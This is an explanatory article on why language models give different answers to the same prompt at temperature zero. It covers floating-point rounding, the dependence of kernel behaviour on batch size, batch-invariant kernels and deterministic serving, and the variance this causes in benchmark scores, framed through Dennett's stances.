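# Hardware nondeterminism, silent hardware faults and the physical stance toward language models

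## Three ways of predicting a machine, and why computer sums depend on order

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one small piece at a time. It can give different answers to the same prompt, usually because the software is designed to pick each piece partly at random from a list of likely candidates. Operators can turn off this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, and in theory the answer then depends only on the model and the prompt. In practice, answers can still vary because of the order in which a chip adds numbers, a fault in compiled code or a defective circuit.

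*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" many times to one model at temperature zero. Every answer reached the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", and then some continued with "Queens, New York" and others with "New York City". Knowing Feynman's biography would not help a person predict which continuation a given request would get, since Queens is part of New York City and both answers are correct. Knowing the model's internal numbers would not obviously help either, since they were the same every time.

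### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how someone playing chess against a computer might predict the computer's next move. He described three strategies, which he called stances, that differ in what the predictor must know and what the predictor assumes.

Someone who takes the design stance predicts the computer's behavior from what its makers built it to do. With the program in hand, they can work out the computer's reply to any move by following the instructions step by step. People take the same stance when they expect a typewriter bell to ring as the carriage nears the margin. They ignore the condition of the particular typewriter, so they make the same prediction for every typewriter of that make. Dennett writes that a design-stance prediction comes true provided that the computer "performs as designed", which he glosses as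 "without breakdown".

The physical stance does not rely on that assumption. One predicts what a particular object will do by applying the laws of nature to its actual physical state, as when one predicts that a branch will snap under snow. In principle, one could predict a chess computer's reply this way, by tracing the electrical energy from the keyboard through every circuit to the printout. Dennett calls that a "pointless and herculean labor" because there are far too many physical variables.

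The intentional stance treats the machine as a rational agent. The predictor ascribes information (beliefs) and goals (desires) to it, works out the best move given both, and predicts that move. Dennett judged that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict by following the code, and that an opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move. As in the design stance, the predictor assumes that the machine works as designed, but here the predictor also assumes that the design is optimal. A broken part or a poorly designed program can therefore make the prediction wrong.

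Dennett regards the choice among the three stances as practical, with no single correct one. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when redesigning it, and the physical stance when repairing it.

Dennett (1981) also notes in *True Believers* that from the intentional stance we can confidently predict that a politician will side with the unions against his party, but not the exact words of his speech. He counts this as a strength, because a prediction that is neutral about details still holds when many of them differ. As Dennett would expect, on the Feynman prompt we can predict from the intentional stance that the model will give a correct birthplace, but not whether it will say Queens or New York City.

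Dennett holds that we can predict a malfunction only from the physical stance, unless someone built the device to fail on schedule. He also wrote in 1971 that the physical stance is "generally reserved for instances of breakdown". This describes how people usually use the stance, and his 1981 essay includes many physical predictions in which nothing is broken, such as a cook's prediction of what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The 1971 sentence also covers only breakdowns whose cause is general and easy to locate, such as a computer that is unplugged or flooded. A chip that almost always multiplies correctly but occasionally gets a wrong answer is broken too, but the physical stance is harder to use on it because its fault is neither general nor easy to locate.

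A failed prediction does not by itself show that anything has broken. In Dennett's example, most people predict when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at the dial. Someone who wants a more accurate prediction uses a more detailed account of the design, which describes the gears but not the metal they are made of. Dennett turns to physics only when somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium. So a person whose prediction has failed can look to a finer description of the design or to the physical state of the object. For the Feynman prompt, the choice depends on how the model's software arrives at a word.

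### How a model selects a token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the program computes one score for every token in its vocabulary, a list that typically runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

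where *T* is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With *T* at 1 the formula uses the scores as they stand. A lower *T* shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens, and as *T* approaches zero the top token takes all of it.

The software can use these probabilities to choose a token by random sampling or by greedy decoding. Random sampling picks each token with its assigned probability, so a token with a probability of 30 percent comes up about three times in ten. Greedy decoding, the temperature-zero case, always picks the most probable token. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) write that greedy decoding should in theory produce identical outputs from identical inputs and parameters, but their experiments show that it often does not.

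Either way, the software appends the selected token to the text and repeats the whole computation on the longer text. One changed token therefore changes the input to every later step, so two answers that first differ by a single word may never match again.

Greedy decoding removes only the randomness of sampling. It always picks the token with the highest score, even if that token leads by just a hundredth of a percentage point. So if one request got "Queens" and another got "New York", the scores must have differed.

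### Kernels, reductions and batches

The model computes the scores through a long chain of arithmetic, most of it matrix multiplication. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, often several thousand. A sum is the most common kind of reduction, an operation that combines many numbers into one. A kernel is a small program that carries out one such operation on an accelerator, the type of chip (usually a graphics processor, or GPU) that runs large models. Servers also process requests together in batches, which saves time because the chip can use each stored number of the model for many users at once.

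A GPU contains many cores that work in parallel, and Thinking Machines explains that how kernels divide sums among them usually depends on the batch size. A large batch contains enough separate sums for each core to do a whole sum alone. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so kernel authors split a single sum among several cores and add up the partial results afterwards. Both arrangements add the same numbers but group them differently.

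Unlike in school arithmetic, the way numbers are grouped in a computer sum can change the result. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), a documentation page for a widely used machine-learning library, warns users about this with an example in which a batch of matrix pairs is multiplied together. PyTorch does not guarantee that the first result will be bitwise identical (equal in every bit) to the result of multiplying the first pair alone, "even though mathematically it's an identical computation".

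### Rounding, and a sum of five numbers

Computer sums depend on order because computers round the results. They store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which, like scientific notation, multiplies a fixed number of significant digits by a power of the base. Thinking Machines gives an example using decimal numbers with three significant digits. In that format, 3450 is 3.45 × 10³ and 0.486 is 4.86 × 10⁻¹. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which needs five digits, so it is rounded to 1250.

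The exact sum of 1230 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 is 1246, which a format with three significant digits cannot hold. If a machine using that format rounds to the nearest value after each addition, the result depends on the order. From left to right, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds back to 1230, and the same happens with each remaining 4, so the result is 1230. If the machine adds the fours together first, it gets 16, which needs no rounding, and 1230 + 16 is 1246, which rounds to 1250. A third order is similar to what happens when a kernel splits a sum between two cores. One core adds 1230 and 4 and gets 1230, while the other adds the remaining three fours and gets 12. Together these make 1242, which rounds to 1240.

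If that sum were one token's score and another token had a score of 1240, the other token would score higher when the additions ran from left to right and lower when the fours were added first.

Mathematicians call addition associative because (*a* + *b*) + *c* always equals *a* + (*b* + *c*). Rounded addition is not associative, a property usually called floating-point non-associativity. Ordinary inputs are enough to show this. Thinking Machines shuffled a list of eight numbers, four positive ones and their negatives, ten thousand times and added them up in each order. The true total is zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

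The dependence on order is deterministic. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) explains that the IEEE 754 standard, which dates from 1985, requires a machine to return the result of each addition as if it had computed the exact answer and then rounded it. The two inputs and the rounding rule determine each result, and the order of the additions determines the total, so anyone who knows the order can work out the last digit with pencil and paper. A chip that returns 1230 for 1230 + 4 in a three-digit format is correctly following the standard. Prediction is harder in practice because the specialized arithmetic units for machine learning often lack clear documentation. Boldo and colleagues report that researchers have to work out what these units do by testing them with carefully chosen numbers.

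### BF16 and FP32

Real chips store numbers in binary digits, or bits. The FP32 format uses 32 bits per number and BF16 uses 16. Both use one bit for the sign and eight for the exponent, so they cover nearly the same range, up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. FP32 has 23 bits left for the fraction and BF16 has 7. (Boldo and colleagues list the precisions as 24 and 8 because they include the leading binary digit, which is always 1 in a normal number and so isn't stored.) In decimal terms, FP32 gives about seven significant digits and BF16 a little over two. Model operators accept the lower precision because BF16 halves the memory and speeds up the arithmetic.

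The five-number sum carries over to BF16 almost unchanged. Between 1024 and 2048, neighboring BF16 numbers are 8 apart, so the machine rounds 1230 to 1232. Adding 4 gives 1236, exactly halfway between 1232 and 1240, and the standard's default rule for ties rounds it back to 1232. Adding four 4s one at a time therefore leaves the total at 1232, while adding 16 at once gives 1248. In FP32, neighboring numbers in that range are about 0.0001 apart, and every order gives 1246.

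FP32 reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Yuan and colleagues add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two orders, and the results differ in their final bits in both BF16 and FP32. When they add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, the order affects only the BF16 result. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart, so a number added to 1 must exceed about 0.0039 to change the total. Neither 0.0016 nor 0.0027 is large enough alone, but their sum, 0.0043, is.

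Most kernels add numbers more precisely than these examples do. According to PyTorch, matrix multiplications on 16-bit numbers typically keep running totals in FP32, although some GPUs may reduce a few intermediate totals to 16 bits for speed, which PyTorch allows by default for BF16. A 16-bit model still rounds its results to 16 bits between operations, and a forward pass through a large model contains hundreds of operations.

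A small numerical difference can be enough to change a word. Yuan and colleagues show two BF16 answers to the same question at the token where they diverge. In one, "know" has a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" has 43.91. In the other, "have" leads by 46.65 to 46.64. Converted back into scores, the lead in the first answer is about 0.125, which is the distance between neighboring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. For scores in that range, a change in the last bit of one of them would wipe out the lead.

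### Levels of design description

A prediction from the design stance depends on how detailed the description of the design is. Dennett pointed out in 1971 that the smallest parts in the description might be strategy-generators, multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches. So even a description of hardware in terms of transistors belongs to the design stance, not the physical stance, as long as one assumes that each transistor works as designed.

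Philosophers of computing have since made longer lists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* presents one by Giuseppe Primiero that runs from the intention behind a system through specification, algorithm, source code and machine code to physical execution. Each level determines what counts as correct at the level below. For a language model, three levels of design description are the most useful.

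The most abstract description of the model is a mathematical function that maps the prompt and the model's parameters to a list of scores, using exact real numbers. Addition is associative in this description, and the function does not depend on other users' requests. Unless the top scores tie exactly, it gives each prompt one greedy answer.

The next level down describes the program, including its order of operations, number formats, rounding and how each kernel groups its sums. If the grouping depends on the batch size, then the batch size is one of the program's inputs, and anyone predicting the output needs to know it as well as the prompt.

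The compiled machine code is more detailed still. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a particular chip, and the translation can alter the arithmetic. Monniaux (2007) warned in *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* that the meaning of a floating-point program may depend on more than its source code, including the compiler's choices. One such choice is whether to use a fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes *ab* + *c* and rounds once at the end instead of after each operation. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 is 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. The same source code can return 0.0088 if the compiler uses the fused instruction, which subtracts before it rounds.

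The five-number sum shows how the descriptions differ in what they predict:

| Description | What it adds | Prediction for 1230 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical function | The formula, in exact numbers | 1246 |
| Program with its order of operations | Number format, rounding, grouping of the sum | 1230, 1240 or 1250, depending on the grouping |
| Compiled machine code | The actual instructions and the precision of intermediate results | As above, or 1250 in every order if the running total keeps extra digits |
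| Physical state | The condition of this particular chip | Whatever this adder produces, right or wrong |

The last row differs in kind from the others. Alan Turing separated errors of functioning, in which a machine fails to carry out its instructions, from errors of conclusion, in which it carries them out but the result is still not what anyone wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places errors of functioning only at the level of physical execution. A defective adder causes such errors, and a prediction based on even a complete listing of the machine code would be wrong. A compiler bug does not, because the chip correctly executes the wrong instructions and someone reading the machine code could have predicted the output. Dennett doubted that design terms even apply to a malfunctioning computer, and asked how one would characterize its program state.

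The mathematical function allows only one answer to the Feynman prompt, but the servers gave two. That leaves the order of operations, the compiled code and the chips as possible causes. An experiment can separate them by fixing the order of the additions, leaving the hardware unchanged, and checking whether both birthplaces still appear.

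## One prompt run a thousand times at temperature zero

Thinking Machines sent the Feynman prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, using greedy decoding. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The run produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 answers account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so most of the variation came later. At least 72 of the texts have Feynman born in Queens and differ only after that.

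### The thread-order explanation

Engineers often blame such differences on timing inside the chip. A GPU's cores work at the same time and do not always finish in the same order. If each core adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions changes from run to run, and so does the rounding. Thinking Machines found this explanation in a recent preprint and in online discussions, and calls it the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis.

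Some kernels do behave this way. They use an instruction called an atomic add, which lets many cores add to one stored number without overwriting each other's contributions. The hardware guarantees that every contribution counts, but not the order in which they are added. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), the order depends on factors such as which threads are waiting for data from memory, the clock speed and whether the chip has slowed down because of heat. Predicting the last digit of such a sum would require knowing the physical state of the chip, even if the chip was working perfectly. If thread order explained the Feynman answers, they would call for the physical stance even though no hardware was faulty.

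Thinking Machines tested the idea with a few lines of code. The code multiplies two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices of random BF16 numbers, repeats the multiplication 1,000 times and compares each result with the first. Every result matched the first exactly, although the chip was using floating-point numbers and many cores.

The results match because kernel authors rarely need atomic adds. A kernel can split a sum of 100 numbers into five sums of 20, then add the five totals in a fixed order, which takes very little time. Thinking Machines reports that a typical forward pass, the computation that turns a text into scores for the next token, contains no atomic adds. Atomic adds are more common in training, where the backward pass of attention often uses them.

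Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, checked this independently on unmodified copies of vLLM and Transformers, two widely used programs for running models. Repeated runs gave bitwise identical results as long as the GPU model, software, number format, number of GPUs and batch size stayed the same. Different cards of the same GPU model also gave matching results. A few models with parameters compressed to integers were exceptions. One version of Qwen3-8B gave varying results with a kernel that used atomic adds but stable results with a different kernel.

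Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, report another exception. On an H100, a common NVIDIA GPU, the default attention routine from NVIDIA's cuDNN library gave varying results for a prompt alone in its batch. Switching that routine off stopped the variation, but they did not identify what in the routine caused it. So a forward pass is deterministic with most current kernels, but each new one has to be checked. Thread order remains a possible cause of variation in particular kernels, but it is a poor general explanation of why servers give different answers.

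### How server load changes a sum

Thinking Machines traced the differences to the batch size. In one test, they multiplied the first row of a matrix by a second matrix. Then they multiplied all 2,048 rows by the second matrix and looked only at the first row of the result. In exact arithmetic the two answers are equal. On the GPU, the largest difference between them was 1,669.25, and rerunning the test gives the same difference again. (The inputs run from −1000 to 1000, so a running total can approach a billion before positive and negative products cancel, and the rounding errors are large to match.)

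A server runs one forward pass for each token of an answer, and each pass also processes whatever other requests are active at that moment. The batch size therefore changes with demand, even in the middle of an answer. Three operations in the forward pass contain reductions, and in all three the load can change how a kernel divides the work among the cores.

The simplest is RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalization. A model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, and RMSNorm rescales the list to keep the typical size of the numbers steady from layer to layer. For a list *x* of length *n* with learned weights *w*, the result is

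*y*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ *x*ᵢ / √((*x*₁² + … + *x*ₙ²) / *n*).

The reduction here is the sum of squares. During text generation, each request contributes one list of numbers per step. The most common version of the H100 has 132 cores, so with 200 requests every core has at least one whole list to sum. With 10 requests, 122 cores would be idle if each list went to a single core, so a well-tuned kernel splits each list among several cores and combines their partial totals.

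Matrix multiplication kernels divide the table of results into rectangular tiles and give each tile to one core. In an example from Thinking Machines, tiles of 128 by 128 divide a 1,024 by 1,024 result into 64 pieces, which can occupy at most 64 cores. To use more cores, a kernel can also split each sum into parts. This method is called split-K because K usually stands for the length of the sum.

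The tile size can also affect the rounding directly. GPUs do most matrix arithmetic in circuits called tensor cores, which add several products in a single instruction. Instructions for different tile sizes may add these products in different orders. If the batch is small, most of a large tile would be empty, so the software switches to an instruction for smaller tiles. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

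A model uses the earlier text through an operation called attention. For each new token, it computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a stored key for every earlier token. The comparisons give the weights for a weighted sum of a second set of stored lists, called values. This sum gets longer as the text does. When the model is writing, each request has only one new query at a time, so there may be little work to divide among the chip's cores except the sum itself. A split-KV kernel divides the keys and values into enough pieces to fill the chip. With 1,000 keys and room for four pieces, each piece has 250 keys. If more requests are active, each request needs fewer pieces, so the sum is grouped differently.

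The grouping in attention can also depend on how much of a request's own text the server has already processed. Servers store the keys and values of processed text in a cache. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and a request has 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles the cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens arrive together, it needs four blocks.

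Other people's prompts can shift this division too. SGLang, another widely used serving program, processes long prompts in chunks of limited size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post from the organization behind SGLang, gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts and a chunk limit of 8,192 tokens. The first chunk holds all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If the first prompt were 1,000 tokens shorter, the second would be split 1,000 tokens later.

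Only the sizes matter, however. When Cankaya varied the other requests in a batch, their wording never affected the result. Batches of four and five requests also sometimes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

### From the last digit to a different answer

The earlier sum 1230 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4, which comes to 1230, 1240 or 1250 depending on the grouping, shows how server load can change a word. Suppose this sum is the score for "Queens" and "New York" scores 1240. On a busy server, one core adds the five numbers from left to right and gets 1230, so greedy decoding picks "New York". On a quiet server, the kernel gives 1230 to one core and the fours to another, the total is 1250, and greedy decoding picks "Queens". If the kernel instead groups one of the fours with the 1230, the total is 1240 and the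 tokens tie. SGLang breaks ties by picking the token that comes first in the vocabulary.

Scores can be this close in practice. Qi and colleagues found a case in which one token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, a single BF16 step at that magnitude, and a competing token overtook it. The cuDNN routine caused this drop, not the batch, but a change of the same size has the same effect whatever its source.

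For most tokens, no alternative is that close. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent the same requests to a shared server at six per second and compared the answers, each 512 tokens long. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched to the end. Once a token differed, most pairs of answers diverged almost immediately. The Feynman answers also share a long opening, and across 1,000 tokens there are many chances for a near-tie.

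Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, tested the effect of load more directly. They ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through SGLang at three levels of load, using greedy decoding and keeping everything else the same. The text of the answer changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but the final number changed on only 33 and 16, respectively. In SGLang's deterministic mode, none of the text changed.

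### A deterministic server with unpredictable answers

Thinking Machines lists four statements that seem to conflict but are all true:

1. Some GPU kernels are nondeterministic.
2. All the kernels in a language model's forward pass are deterministic.
3. The forward pass of a server such as vLLM is also deterministic.
4. Everyone who uses the server sees nondeterministic results.

A forward pass normally uses no nondeterministic kernels, such as those with atomic adds, though Cankaya and Qi and colleagues found exceptions. Users can still get different answers to the same prompt because the server's input is the whole set of requests, grouped into batches, and each user controls and sees only one request. If the same requests came again in the same batches, each would get the same answer, down to the last bit of every score. But the calculation also depends on how many other people are using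 the service at that moment, which is effectively random to the user. Thinking Machines adds that the same would happen on a server with ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips, since the cause is the varying load.

So someone can predict from the design stance whether a request gets "Queens" if they know the batch sizes and their description of the design includes the order of operations. Servers do not normally report batch sizes, but they could. Cankaya points out that recording the batch size takes only one extra whole number per forward pass. The predictor does not need to know the condition of the individual chip, provided that the chip works.

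The description would have to be very detailed, though. The serving software chooses among many kernels and settings based on batch size, and Xin and colleagues found that the source code does not show which of them give the same results. In one model, two tile widths for the same attention kernel gave different values for 31 of 32 token probabilities. In another, 18 different settings for a matrix kernel agreed bit for bit with the one that SGLang's deterministic mode uses. They could tell the two cases apart only by running the kernels and comparing the results.

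### Batch-invariant kernels

If the varying batch size is the cause, kernels that add a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size should make the answers identical. Thinking Machines calls such kernels batch-invariant, meaning that a request's numerical result does not depend on what else is in its batch. The order may still depend on the request itself, for example on its length.

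For RMSNorm, the easiest solution is to give each list to a single core at every batch size. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but small batches finish quickly anyway. Thinking Machines compiled one matrix multiplication kernel, with one tile size and no split-K, and used it every time. They estimate that this is about 20 percent slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown for the same kernels on a matrix shape from Llama-3.1-8B, where the batch-invariant version reached at most 194 trillion operations per second and cuBLAS reached 527 trillion.

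Attention is harder, because a kernel that never splits the sum can be very slow when the text is long and there are few requests. Thinking Machines still split the sum, but fixed the size of the pieces rather than their number. With a size of 256, a request with 1,000 keys always has three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. They also made the software write new keys and values into the cache before the sum begins, so that the arrangement is the same whether the server processed the text all at once or in parts.

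With these kernels, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were identical across a million token choices. Only the software had changed, so a circuit that occasionally made mistakes would have kept making them.

Identical answers are not necessarily more accurate. In the five-number example, a kernel that always adds from left to right gives "Queens" a score of 1230 on every run. The exact score is 1246, so "Queens" should beat a rival at 1240, but with this kernel it always loses.

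Thinking Machines measured how much deterministic inference slowed generation in a separate test, in which Qwen3-8B on one GPU generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42.

### Deterministic serving in 2026

Both of the main open-source serving programs now have a deterministic mode. SGLang's came less than two weeks after the Thinking Machines post. In LMSYS's tests, a prompt that had produced as many as 18 different outputs in 50 trials produced only one with the mode on. At first the mode worked only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, also gives an example with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The mode is off by default.

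vLLM's corresponding page, *Batch Invariance*, still labels the feature as beta. The tested models include DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. An earlier version of the page listed NVIDIA's H-series or B-series GPUs as a requirement. The feature now also runs on somewhat older NVIDIA chips and on accelerators from AMD and Intel, and a separate vLLM page covers Huawei's Ascend chips.

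Some model developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, write their own kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its V4 models, describes a batch-invariant set. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS throughout and gave up split-K in most cases. For attention, it uses one kernel that keeps a whole sequence on a single core and another that spreads the sequence over several cores but adds in exactly the same order. DeepSeek says the overhead of this method is negligible but gives no figure.

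Published measurements of the open-source modes, including one by SGLang's own developers, show higher costs, and they vary a great deal:

| Measured by | Deterministic mode | Test | Cost compared with the normal mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS | SGLang, two fastest attention kernels | Qwen3-8B, one GPU, 256 requests | 24 to 46 percent more time |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang | Llama-3.1-8B, 4,096 requests | 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second |
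| Xin and colleagues | SGLang | 30- and 70-billion-parameter models, four GPUs, simulated traffic | 1.6 to 6.3 times the waiting time per token |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM | The same models and GPUs | 2.8 to 10.3 times the waiting time per token |

The highest figures partly reflect queueing, because a backlog builds up when requests arrive faster than a slow server can answer them. Xin and colleagues found that a single generation step took between 1.36 and 2 times as long in SGLang's deterministic mode, which is closer to the other measurements. Even one request that needs a deterministic answer can slow down the others. Gond and colleagues got 931 tokens per second from SGLang when they ran 11 requests together, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch then had to use the slower kernels.

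Several groups have tried to get the same guarantee with less overhead. Gond and colleagues let the fast kernels write a stretch of text, then recompute it in a batch of fixed size and discard everything after the first token that does not match. With one deterministic request in 11, this gave 911 tokens per second. The method in *CoRun* (2026) pads each batch to a standard shape, so that ordinary kernels always group their sums in the same way. Qi and colleagues also fix the shape. Their faster version added less than 1 percent to the time of ordinary batching in PyTorch, but the guarantee holds only while the batch size stays the same. Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast kernels and stop the software from choosing among them according to the batch. They report waiting times of 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal mode's. All of these groups measured their own systems. Gond and colleagues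 suggest that high overhead may be why operators still use deterministic modes mainly for debugging and verification.

The answer can still depend on the number of GPUs. Large models often need several, and a common arrangement called tensor parallelism gives each GPU a slice of every layer. Some sums are then split across the GPUs, which must add their partial totals together. Two GPUs group the numbers differently from four, even if each kernel is batch-invariant.

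*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems, using every combination of four GPU counts (1, 2, 4 and 8) and three batch sizes with a fixed random seed. In the normal mode, the 12 combinations gave 12 different texts for every problem. With batch-invariant kernels, they still gave an average of 7.87 different texts per problem. Zhang and colleagues then wrote kernels that add numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on up a fixed tree. The additions are the same whether one GPU works through the whole tree or two GPUs take half each. With these kernels, all 12 combinations gave the same text for each problem, but the runs took 22 to 63 percent longer than in the normal mode.

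A change of GPU type is harder to correct for. How many products a tensor core adds at once, and in what order, is built into the chip and differs between generations. Cankaya found that results differed between GPU models and after major updates to the kernel libraries. Even batch invariance needs testing on each kind of chip. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, an account by the developer monishver11, describes a vLLM test that should produce the same text in two ways with batch invariance switched on. The test failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs and passed on other hardware.

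## One benchmark run on twelve hardware configurations

Both versions of the Feynman answer gave a correct birthplace, but the same effect can change a model's score on a test that marks each answer right or wrong. Yuan and colleagues measured how much the score changes in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025). They gave the same questions to the same models, with greedy decoding, on twelve hardware configurations: every combination of two GPU types (NVIDIA's A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32).

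The four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and could use up to 32,768 tokens per question. The other two answer more directly and had a limit of 2,048 tokens. The tests included AIME'24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Yuan and colleagues ran each model in BF16, FP16 and FP32. BF16 and FP16 are both 16-bit formats, but FP16 has 10 bits for the fraction and BF16 has 7.

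The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations, in percentage points:

| Model | BF16: AIME'24 | BF16: MATH500 | FP16: AIME'24 | FP16: MATH500 | FP32: AIME'24 | FP32: MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
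| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

The abstract reports "up to 9% variation in accuracy", but this figure is smaller than the gap between the best and worst scores. On the six A100 configurations, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 14, 14, 11, 13, 16 and 14 of the 30 problems in BF16, so its score ranged from 36.7 to 53.3 percent. In FP32 it solved 13 every time. Since the variation disappeared when only the number format changed, defective chips are not needed to explain it.

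### Near-ties and long answers

The answers split where two tokens are almost tied, as "know" and "have" were in the pair of BF16 answers shown earlier. In the first of those answers, "know" scored about 0.125 higher than "have". In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared greedy answers from three models on the A100, L40S and H100. At the first token where two GPUs disagreed in BF16, the median lead was also 0.125.

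Cooper and colleagues also measured how common near-ties are, using 2.6 million token choices. The top token usually had a large lead. The median lead was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, and a lead of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as probable as the runner-up. But about 1 percent of leads were below 0.1, and about 1 in 10,000 were below 0.001. For leads this small, the share below *x* is roughly ρ*x*, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17.

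A token flips when a change of hardware shifts the lead by more than its size and in the right direction. The probability of a flip is therefore about half the share of leads that are smaller than the shift. Between GPU types, the median shift in BF16 was 0.063. Taking ρ as 0.1, the probability is about 0.1 × 0.063 / 2, or one flip in roughly 320 tokens. If *p* is this probability, the chance that an answer of *L* tokens contains at least one flip is

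1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ.

This comes to about 27 percent for 100 tokens and 96 percent for 1,000. Cooper and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation with the measured distributions, and in the median case it gave 1.5 times the divergence rate they observed. So one can estimate how often answers will diverge without knowing the order of operations, but one needs that order to predict which answers will diverge and at which word.

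In BF16 on AIME'24, the average first difference between runs came early for all four models, at tokens 46 and 67 for the two reasoning models and tokens 22 and 82 for the other two. The greater number of near-ties in longer answers therefore does not fully explain why the reasoning models' scores varied more. A reasoning model also writes thousands more tokens after the first difference, and all of them depend on the token that changed. One run can therefore take a different approach from another, or make a mistake that the other avoids.

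Answer length also varied across the twelve configurations. For each AIME'24 question, Yuan and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the answer's length. In BF16 this averaged about 9,200 tokens for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 119 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Researchers who try to shorten a model's reasoning could mistake the effect of a hardware change for a large reduction in answer length from their method.

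The non-reasoning models' AIME scores were also stable partly because they were so low. When Yuan and colleagues sampled answers at random, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved about 11 percent of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 4 percent. A model's score can't vary much if it fails nearly every problem on every run. In BF16, the text of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers differed among configurations on all 30 problems, but the standard deviation of its score was about half a problem.

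### What nine points means on a test of 30 problems

A useful comparison for the figure of 9.15 points is a model whose every run is a fresh, independent attempt. If it solves problem *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the standard deviation of its score is

√(Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) / 30.

The product *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) is at most 0.25, so the standard deviation is at most √(0.25 / 30), or about 9.1 points. It reaches that limit only if every *p*ᵢ is 0.5. The measured value is slightly above the limit, but a standard deviation estimated from twelve runs has a standard error of about 2 points.

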